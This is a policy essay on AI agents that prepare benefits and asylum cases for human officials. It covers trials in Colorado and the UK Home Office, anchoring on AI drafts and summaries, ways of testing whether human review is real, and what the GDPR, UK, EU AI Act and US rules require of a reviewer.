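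In the shop assistant's case, the agent would read her form, the tax data, her tenancy agreement, her bank statements and the office's guidance. It would list the facts with their sources, point out that the two income figures conflict, and draft a question to her employer. Once the employer replied, the agent would update the summary and list what was still unresolved, such as whether her friend counts as a partner. The caseworker would read the summary, ask any further questions and decide the claim. The agent would then turn his decision and reasons into a letter for him to check.

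An instruction not to decide claims isn't enough to stop the agent, because a language model may fail to follow it. The office needs a control outside the model. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a product page from Amazon's cloud division, describes one. A separate program compares each action the agent attempts with written rules, and one rule that forbids an action outweighs any number that permit it. In the example on the page, an agent may approve a routine renewal of food assistance if its confidence is at least 92%, but not if the household's income has changed. A benefits office that wanted the agent only to prepare cases might write:

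```
permit: read the form, tax data, tenancy agreement and statements
permit: draft questions, summaries and letters
permit: send a question that sets no deadline
forbid: send a letter that sets a deadline
forbid: grant, refuse, suspend or close a claim
```

The rule about deadlines matters because an agent that can set a ten-day deadline can end a claim without issuing a refusal, if the office automatically closes claims when people don't reply. Michigan's fraud system treated an unanswered questionnaire as an admission, so sending the questionnaire was already part of the decision.

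Permissions control what an agent does, but not how it influences the official. All five rules would allow the agent to leave the tenancy agreement out of its summary. Permissions are also easy to change. AWS presents drafting for approval as a stage in which an agency measures the agent's accuracy before letting it handle routine cases alone. Refusals still go to people in the next stage, but in the final stage the agent has full authority over selected types of case. An agency that wants officials to keep deciding refusals should say so in a published rule that the project team can't edit.

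### Five ways to hand over a case

The agent can leave the official with a lot to decide or almost nothing.

| What the caseworker gets | In the shop assistant's case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A file without a recommendation | Both income figures, with sources and dates | The agent chooses what goes in |
| Arguments for both outcomes | Reasons to count the friend as a partner, and reasons not to | A hopeless argument can read as well as a good one |
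| A recommendation with reasons | "Refuse, because income exceeds the limit" | He looks for facts that support it |
| A finished draft | A refusal letter, ready to send | Disagreeing means writing another letter |
| The file first, and the AI's view after he records his own | The two figures, then "refuse" | He records a token view to get to the answer |

A file without a recommendation suits a claim that depends on a disputed fact, because the caseworker mainly needs to know whom to call. Arguments for both outcomes are more useful when the facts are clear but it isn't clear how the rules apply to them, such as whether someone counts as a "partner". When a claim has only one possible result, such arguments would waste the caseworker's time.

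A finished draft saves the most typing, but it makes the drafted outcome easier to choose than the alternative. An office could avoid this by having the agent draft both a grant and a refusal for every contested claim, which would cost very little. Better still, the agent could write the letter after the decision, from reasons the caseworker has given. Otherwise the letter may give good reasons that nobody used to make the decision.

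### How an accurate summary can settle the outcome

A caseworker can reason perfectly from a summary and still get the wrong answer. Suppose that when tax data put someone's income above the limit, a full investigation finds that 10 in 100 claimants are eligible after all. The odds of eligibility are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that a form declaring lower pay is three times as common among the eligible claimants as among the others, and that an employer filing exactly the same pay two months in a row is 12 times as common. Multiplying the odds by each of these numbers gives the chance that the shop assistant is eligible:

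| What the summary mentions | Odds | Chance she is eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Tax data above the limit | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Also the lower figure on her form | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Also the identical filing for February | 4 to 1 | 80% |

These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two clues are independent. But they show that if the agent leaves out the February filing, the caseworker has good reason to think she is ineligible, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

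Wording can have a similar effect. "She declared 610 euros less than her employer reported" and "her employer reported identical pay for February and March" are both accurate, but only the first sounds like an accusation. Headings can also matter. If the agent writes "Household: lives alone", it has dropped the question about the friend before anyone has considered it.

The agent can avoid some of this by linking each statement to its source, listing the documents it didn't use, and including the strongest facts against the likely outcome. Human assistants also choose which facts to include and how to present them, and a tired caseworker who skims 60 pages may miss more than a model would. However, when one model summarises every file, it may leave out the same kind of fact each time.

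### The Colorado trial

Colorado's unemployment insurance office ran an unusually careful trial of AI preparation. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why the worker left a job, the official who decides the claim, called an adjudicator, sends one or both of them follow-up questions. This fact-finding can take weeks. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state and the US Department of Labor to design a tool that drafts the questions, and tested it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

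The tool used two language models. One read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among these or typed others, and the second model drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, small enough to run inside the state's secure system, which claimants' data weren't allowed to leave. The researchers trained the question-writing model on 46,000 examples based on the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

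Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers drew 200 old claims filed by people who had quit their jobs and assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators handled ten claims a week and used the tool in alternate weeks. Whether they started with or without it was random. One adjudicator was promoted and didn't finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

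Six people from the quality assurance team and senior management then chose which of two questionnaires for the same claim they would rather send, without knowing who or what had written either. Their 1,598 comparisons also covered questionnaires that the model had written alone and the ones that the state had originally sent. In the table, *p* is the chance of seeing a difference at least this big if there were no true difference.

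| Comparison | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time, with and without the tool | 4 seconds shorter with it | 0.8 |
| Questions asked, with and without the tool | 4.3 and 3.8 | 0.002 |
| Quality, with and without the tool | No clear preference in 750 comparisons | 0.37 |
| Model alone against the original questionnaire | Model preferred in 54%, original in 31% | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator without the tool against the original | Adjudicator preferred in 56%, original in 26% | 0.001 |
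| Adjudicator with the tool against the model alone | Adjudicator with the tool strongly preferred | under 0.001 |

The tool saved no measurable time and didn't noticeably improve the questions. Adjudicators said it helped them dispose of easy claims, but that on complex ones they spent the time they saved editing the draft. Only half thought it saved time, but all eight called it useful and six said they would use it regularly, so a state that relied on a staff survey would have adopted it.

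Adjudicators in the control group, who worked without AI, also wrote better questions than those in the old questionnaires. A state that compared the AI's questions only with its own past work would have missed this, and would probably have made the mistake of adopting the AI too. Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons for the control group's improvement. The adjudicators who took part may have been better than average, since managers helped choose them. They had no backlog to clear, and the trial's screen put all the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. If the screen or the lack of hurry explains the gain, Colorado could get the same gain without a language model.

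Magesh and colleagues write that the model alone "significantly outperformed" the old questionnaires, but this rests on 90 comparisons with a *p* of 0.1, which is weak evidence. They also conclude that the model performs much like an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that reviewers preferred the adjudicators' own questions to the model's.

The results were more hopeful for two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers rated their unaided drafts below their colleagues', but this gap disappeared when they used the tool. The tool may therefore help weaker or newer staff, the people an office has to hire in a crisis. But this result comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, so it justifies little more than another trial.

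The adjudicators edited most of the model's drafts, sending 22% unchanged and throwing out 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. But the tool only drafted questions, and a poor question may waste a claimant's time without refusing anyone. The trial therefore can't show whether a draft refusal would influence an adjudicator's judgment. The models are also far out of date. Drafts from a current model would probably need less editing, which might produce the time savings that Colorado didn't find but might also give adjudicators less reason to read closely.

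### Britain's asylum summaries

Britain's Home Office uses AI to summarise evidence in asylum cases, where a mistake could send someone back to persecution. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Another tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots from 2024. Caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, for 334 cases with summaries and 95 in the comparison group.

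Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed those that were inaccurate or incomplete, which were 9% of the total. The evaluation reports that the summaries made no difference to the quality of decisions, but it tested only summaries that had passed this check. The 23 minutes don't appear to include the specialists' time. Even after the check, 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries.

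The Home Office gave the search tool to all its asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked only 203 summaries from April to July 2026, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% of these failed the first check. Specialists rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original sample.

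The 203 summaries were randomly chosen, so they are enough to show that the true share failing both checks is probably between 10% and 20%, even though they are a small percentage of the total. The bigger worry is that the other summaries reached caseworkers without the screening used in the pilot. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, that would be about 10,500. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) states that caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for errors in the same four months. Caseworkers who notice a bad summary may just ignore it and read the transcript, so the number of reports is a poor estimate of how many errors they noticed and a poor basis for monitoring the tool.

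The 9% and 22% aren't strictly comparable, because the tests were different. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. After the rollout, a summary could fail for being factually inconsistent or for not helping the reader get oriented in the case. The form also has a score for whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low score on this can't make a summary fail. A summary can therefore pass despite omitting important facts, which is the error a caseworker would find hardest to see. It is also unknown how the errors vary by nationality, language or complexity, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes of the pilot.

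Ministers' main defence is that the summary doesn't replace anything. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved come from transcript review, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead. The objection is fair but may go too far. Forty-nine minutes is still a long time to spend on a transcript, and some caseworkers said they used the summary as a refresher. In a survey by the official borders inspector, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same official normally conducts the interview and decides the claim. Someone who conducted the interview is much better placed to spot an omission, as were the Allegheny County screeners who had listened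 to the call.

In the survey reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 84% of the 252 caseworkers who responded thought senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%, so an AI tool that leaves quality unchanged would leave it below target. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months. Most caseworkers may soon be people who have never done the job without AI summaries.

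Tuckett also found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied, and that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. The Home Office doesn't permit Copilot for this work. Rules that limit an official agent don't stop staff from using other chatbots.

Some of the faults look easy to fix. The designers left page references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple. The tools also run on GPT-4o, which is much older than the best current models. Summarizing with a better model would still involve selecting what to leave out.

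The claimant is best able to spot an omission, but can correct only the interview record and never sees the summary. The Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it used AI. Showing them the summary before officials decide would cost more than it would in a benefits office, because asylum seekers might need a translation and a lawyer's help, but the stakes are also much higher.

Outsiders still know little about how the tools perform. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on public access to official documents, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). By October the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning the following year's inspections. The Home Office promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's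 *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

Open Rights Group also calculated that monthly asylum decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier, and that the wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Both figures depend on staffing and policy, so they don't show that the summaries slowed anyone down. But the 23 minutes haven't yet produced a visible increase in output.

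### Drafts and anchors

People tend to stick close to the first number or suggestion they see, even when they have reason to move away from it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A Thomson Reuters commentary applies the idea to legal drafting and calls it the "First Draft Trap". In its account, a lawyer who starts from an AI's draft has already accepted its direction and framing, and only edits from then on. The commentary offers no experimental test of this, but it is easy to imagine the same thing happening in a benefits office. A caseworker given a draft refusal might correct the date, soften a sentence and feel that he had worked hard on the claim, without checking whether the income figure was right.

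Some judges avoid this by using AI only after they have decided. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, once he has settled on the outcome. In a survey of 112 federal judges that he co-wrote, more than 60% said they had used a popular AI tool at least once in their judicial work.

An experiment in Pakistan offers evidence that officials can work faster with AI and still decide cases themselves. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash gave judges JudgeGPT, an assistant based on GPT-4, and trained some of them to use it. Training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use the AI only to write up their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Judges asked the AI to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning by itself in only about a fifth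 of requests.

Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases. A language model compared pairs of judgments and rated the one written after the training better 59% of the time. Two experienced lawyers checked its analysis of 90 pairs and agreed with it 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The gain in quality is therefore modest, and it depends on model ratings that experts often disagree with. The experiment tested training, not the order of work, so it can't show how much of the gain came from judges deciding first.

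AI can also check the decision at the very end. Judges in Britain's immigration tribunals may not use AI for analysis, but they can have it compare a decision with the evidence and submissions and point out anything the decision fails to address (Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*). The simulated check on American food assistance decisions worked much the same way.

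### Recording a view first

An office can require caseworkers to record a provisional outcome before they see the one the AI proposes. The caseworker reads the file and enters an outcome, with one fact that supports it. The software saves this entry and only then shows the AI's proposed outcome. If the two outcomes match, the caseworker issues the decision. If they differ, the caseworker or a colleague reviews the evidence again.

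The benefit comes from caseworkers judging claims independently of the software. In the earlier example, the software was wrong in 3% of claims, the record gave no hint of the mistake in a third of those, and quick sign-off left about 3% of claims wrong. Now suppose caseworkers record their own view before seeing the software's, and get 95% of claims right when the record is good enough. They will disagree with the software about nearly all the errors that the record can reveal. If someone settles each disagreement correctly, only 1.1% of claims stay wrong, almost all because of bad records.

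This takes work, because caseworkers make mistakes too. In almost 5% of claims, the caseworker will be wrong and the software right. An office with a million claims will have about 67,500 disagreements in all, and the caseworker will be wrong in most of them. This is a good reason to keep the AI's view in the process. But if a busy office settles disagreements by adopting the software's answer, it will have paid caseworkers to read the claims and gained nothing from it.

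The calculations also assume that caseworkers and software make different mistakes. If caseworkers read a summary written by an AI agent, they may miss the same facts the agent missed, and their views will not be independent because they will be based on the facts it selected. Caseworkers should therefore work from the original documents, at least for the fact most likely to decide the claim. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by randomly assigning caseworkers to see an AI's view before or after recording their own.

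### When the split becomes sign-off

An official who decides a case prepared by AI has the same formal power to choose as one who signs off an AI's proposal, so the two arrangements can look the same on an organisation chart. They differ in what the official can do in practice. The caseworker is deciding the shop assistant's claim if he can open her form from the summary, ring her employer without falling behind, and grant the claim as easily as refuse it. He is signing off if he has a finished refusal on the screen, 240 claims to get through that day, and a supervisor to persuade whenever he disagrees.

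An office can measure how much the AI's recommendations influence decisions by withholding some of them at random. Suppose officials decide 1,000 claims with a recommendation and 1,000 similar claims without one, and they refuse 14% of the first group and 10% of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tries, so the recommendations are probably changing outcomes. Re-examining claims from both groups in full would show whether the recommendations improve decisions. The office can test AI summaries the same way, by giving some officials only the original file.

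A short pilot may understate the influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper, models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as a larger share of cases includes them. The paper assumes this effect rather than measuring it, but it is plausible. Colorado's adjudicators had the tool only every other week, so they kept practising without it. An office that adopts AI for all its claims should still withhold it from a few.

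If officials start merely signing off on what the AI prepares, public complaints are unlikely to reveal it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than a human judge's. This gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the person barely scrutinised it, though among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. An agency can therefore gain public confidence by adding an official who barely checks the AI's recommendations.

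Sign-off can also make the agent look more accurate than it is. An agency that follows AWS's stages will give an agent more freedom once its record is good enough, and the easiest record to collect is how often officials accept its drafts. If officials accept drafts because they are anchored on them, the acceptance rate rises, and the agency may conclude that it no longer needs the officials. The agency should instead score the agent against cases that someone has decided from the original evidence, without seeing the agent's work.

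## What the law counts as a human decision

Many legal safeguards apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone. A caseworker's two-minute sign-off may do little to correct a wrong refusal, but if the law counts it as a human decision, the claimant loses those safeguards and may be worse off than if no caseworker had been involved.

The usual legal test is meaningful human involvement, which means that a person, not only a machine, took the decision. In Britain, if software alone refuses a claim, the office must tell the claimant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person look at it if she asks. If a caseworker was meaningfully involved, the claimant can still appeal in the ordinary way but doesn't have these extra rights.

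An office doesn't save much by having officials sign off on every refusal instead of reviewing refusals on request. Suppose it refuses 100,000 of its million claims a year. Spending two minutes signing off on each refusal would take about two officials. If the office instead automated refusals, and 7.3% of people asked for a person to review theirs (the appeal rate in Michigan's fraud cases), a full 45-minute examination of each would take about four. Those 7,300 people would get a proper review and the other 92,700 would get none, whereas sign-off would give everyone refused a review that probably misses most errors.

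### Article 22 and fabricated involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a ban with exceptions, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, which is the exception benefits offices mostly need.

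Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so even asking who lives with the shop assistant might bring her claim under these limits.

Article 22 covers old fixed-rule programs as well as AI, but it protects only people whose personal data the software processes. A company that loses a permit can't rely on it, and neither could the association that challenged Estonia's logging permits.

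European data protection authorities warn in their guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation can't avoid the ban in Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result doesn't count as human involvement.

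Courts have enforced this against companies. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's human review of drivers accused of fraud was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to do. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber was also fined 825 million euros over automated decisions. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) points out that Article 22 applies whether an organisation built its software or bought it. A benefits office therefore can't pass the duty to its supplier.

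### When a score is the decision

A bank refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

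The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could have asked the bank to explain the logic behind it. But the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

Under the ruling, if an AI that prepares cases recommends refusal and a refusal follows nearly every time, a claimant can argue that the recommendation was the decision, whoever signed the letter. The argument is somewhat weaker when a single agency runs the software and decides the claim, because that agency can explain both the software and the decision. But the agency could use a nominal reviewer to evade the ban, a risk that also concerned the Court.

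The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement can't settle the question, but the office can use the earlier test and withhold some proposals at random. Suppose caseworkers approve 970 of 1,000 proposed refusals, then decide 1,000 similar files without a proposal. If they refuse 950, the proposals changed the outcome in about 2% of cases. If they refuse only 600, the proposals changed it in about 37%, and it is hard to argue that the caseworkers were deciding for themselves. Article 22 doesn't require this test, but the result would be much better evidence of who decides than a job description that gives caseworkers the final say.

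### Britain's Articles 22A to 22C

Britain has largely reversed the EU's rule. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22C of the UK GDPR have generally allowed fully automated decisions, provided people get certain safeguards.

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning software that evaluates things such as a person's health or finances.
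- Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C contains the rights to information, to respond, to human intervention and to contest the decision.

A good argument for this approach is that an office that can automate openly has less reason to pay someone to click "approve", and can use its officials' time on people who ask for an official. But Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, notes that the British safeguards in Article 22C don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

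*Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), explains that employers can either involve people meaningfully, which takes a decision outside these rules, or automate it and apply the safeguards. That choice is reasonable if the involvement is real. If it isn't, the employer is breaking the law, but the job applicant may have no way of knowing.

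The duty to explain automated decisions may also tempt public bodies to add a human reviewer. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns that having to explain these decisions clearly may be a barrier to using them widely. It also advises that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. A council that struggles to explain its software might find it easier to add a reviewer than to fix the explanation, but the reviewer will probably struggle to understand the software too.

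Article 22A doesn't specify how long a review must take or what a reviewer must see. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about which cases do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement, so a minister could either approve or rule out two-minute sign-off.

### The parliamentary committee's warning

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined these rules in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It concluded that the "mere presence" of a person doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. By Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee reasoned that the reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time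 to disagree.

A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary will often fail to meet that standard, however conscientious he is, because the agent chose the facts he uses to judge its proposal.

The committee also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people and to explain what they use it for (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). This would help people when decisions about them fall outside Article 22C. An asylum seeker who doesn't know that an AI summary existed can't argue that a caseworker relied on it too heavily.

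None of this is law yet. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November. On that date, ten campaigners and experts urged the prime minister to act in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The group published the letter on 1 December without adding news of a reply.

### Does an official have to investigate the software?

When an official's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22C, a British claimant can still use general public law. Huq argues that the Tameside duty, which requires officials to make reasonable enquiries, already extends to the AI system itself.

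The duty is named after Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan. He doubted that it could select pupils in time for the new school year, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock, one of the judges who ruled against him, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

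Huq would have officials take the same steps with software. If AI materially influences a decision, the authority should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as whether the facts in the file are right. How much it must find out would depend on the legislation and how heavily it relies on the system. In the shop assistant's case, the office might need to know how often employers file the same pay twice and whether anyone had tested the agent on such records.

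Homelessness decisions show how an accurate system can still be unsuitable. English councils often have to decide whether a homeless person is "vulnerable", which the courts take to mean significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person would be if homeless. A model might predict very well who will end up sleeping on the street, but that prediction doesn't establish whether someone is vulnerable in this sense. An official could check every fact in the applicant's file and never notice that the score measures the wrong thing.

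The main obstacle is the wide discretion that courts give authorities. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, a test known as the *Wednesbury* standard. Showing that further enquiries would have been sensible isn't enough.

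The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to know whether the system works.

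The choice of standard could decide a case. Suppose a council tests its tool on 200 old applications from another city and finds that the results match officials' decisions in 95% of them. A court might well accept this as a reasonable enquiry under the ordinary standard, but under a stricter one it could ask how many of the 200 applicants had a mental illness and whether the officials had been right. Huq's approach is easier for courts to adopt because it needs no new test, but courts would probably catch more weak evaluations under Craig's.

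Existing cases give both some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. An officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the court didn't accept this as a substitute for checking the software. The ruling was based on the duty of public bodies to consider equality, not on *Tameside*, but it required an authority to investigate the software. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the government has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. This fits Craig's view that the standard should rise with the stakes.

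Lawyers are already applying these ideas. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source and quality of its key inputs. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the Home Office for not adequately assessing how far its tools discriminate or how they affect the quality of decisions. Under Huq's argument, such gaps could make individual asylum decisions unlawful, though a claimant would still have to persuade a court that the missing information was important enough.

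### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of oversight as well as the decision. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and many uses of AI in asylum and migration. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

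Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't always prevent it. In the European Commission's own hiring and lending experiment, the biased AI affected whom participants chose despite a warning.

Overseers may also be unable to see the problem they are supposed to correct. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, suggests that the anomalies they should respond to may include unfair outputs. But a caseworker who handles one claim at a time can't tell that the system refuses women more often than men with similar earnings, because detecting that pattern requires comparing thousands of outcomes.

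The AI Act has threshold problems too. A system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A supplier might argue that its claims-summarising agent only prepares cases, while a claimant might argue that the agent profiles her by evaluating her finances. Describing the work as preparation may remove most of the Act's duties, even though preparing a decision can amount to taking it under the *SCHUFA* ruling.

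The Act also isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A simple program that averaged annual pay, as Robodebt did, would therefore probably fall outside Article 14 of the Act but within Article 22 of the GDPR.

As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied Article 14 to benefits systems from 2 August 2026, with extra time until August 2030 for many systems that public authorities already used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the August 2026 date until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore needs to check the date in the amended law.

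### A checklist with numbers in it

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This is a stricter test than whether the reviewer had the power to disagree. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 30% of errors but wrongly changed 1% of correct proposals, so the error rate rose from 3% to 3.07%. They had the power to disagree and used it, but their involvement wouldn't be meaningful under this definition.

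The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives EU institutions practical questions for applying the idea. These include whether operators have a maximum workload per shift, whether they can halt the whole system without reprisal, and whether managers periodically test how well operators decide without the software. The checklist also suggests that at least two people independently check high-stakes decisions, with a procedure for settling disagreements.

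Under the checklist, institutions would also record and analyse every override, track how many errors overseers detect, and audit a defined share of logs, such as 10%. In an office with a million claims, fully examining 10% at 45 minutes each would take 50 officials, five times as many as the 2% audit. A quick look at the logs would take much less time but would miss errors that only a phone call could reveal.

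The EDPS advises against launching a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. That is sensible for a program that keeps making mistakes, but it would be a poor reason to reject one designed to send every difficult claim to an official. The checklist is for self-assessment and isn't a formal test of compliance, so meeting every item on it doesn't prove that an institution's oversight is lawful.

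### American federal rules

In the United States, the main federal rules on government AI are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including their access to important government services. This definition makes it harder for an agency to avoid the rules by having an official sign the decision, because a signed decision can still rest mainly on the AI's output.

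For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before launch, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal to a person. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that did not meet these requirements. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

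The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a refused claimant generally can't sue under it. It also doesn't govern state benefits offices, such as those in Michigan and Colorado. State laws vary widely. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement", and a Kentucky public-sector law that makes human review depend on the risk or the use. A law that requires only "involvement" doesn't rule out even the quickest sign-off.

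### Estonia and Germany start from the type of decision

Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. The clear part of a benefits rule fits this test quite well. But the test would rule out an automatic decision on whether the shop assistant's friend is a "partner", even if the software had an excellent record.

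Estonia's courts allow more automation, since the logging-permit ruling lets agencies automate even discretionary decisions if they are standard. Nyman-Metcalf's 2026 account still describes the reform of administrative procedure as planned, so for now agencies rely on the court rulings and on laws for particular services.

Both approaches avoid arguments about whether two minutes of review are enough, but only for decisions that clearly fall into one category. When the law requires an official to decide a case, somebody still has to make sure that the official actually does so.

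### What each one asks of the reviewer

| Law or guidance | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the agency must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its guidelines | All the relevant data | Change the decision | How far people are involved, and when |
| UK Articles 22A–22C | Not specified | Take a meaningful part | Nothing specific about the review |
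| *Tameside*, as Huq reads it | The facts, and whether the system is suitable and reliable | Seek more information first | Nothing specific, but it needs evidence if challenged |
| EU AI Act | The system's limits and the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or stop it | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| EDPS checklist | Known failures and the risk of automation bias | Override it, or halt the whole system | Every override, and how many errors reviewers catch |
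| US federal memorandum | How to operate the system and interpret its output | Intervene when necessary | An impact assessment |
| Estonian case law | The law and the facts | Decide complex or unusual cases | Reasons for the decision |

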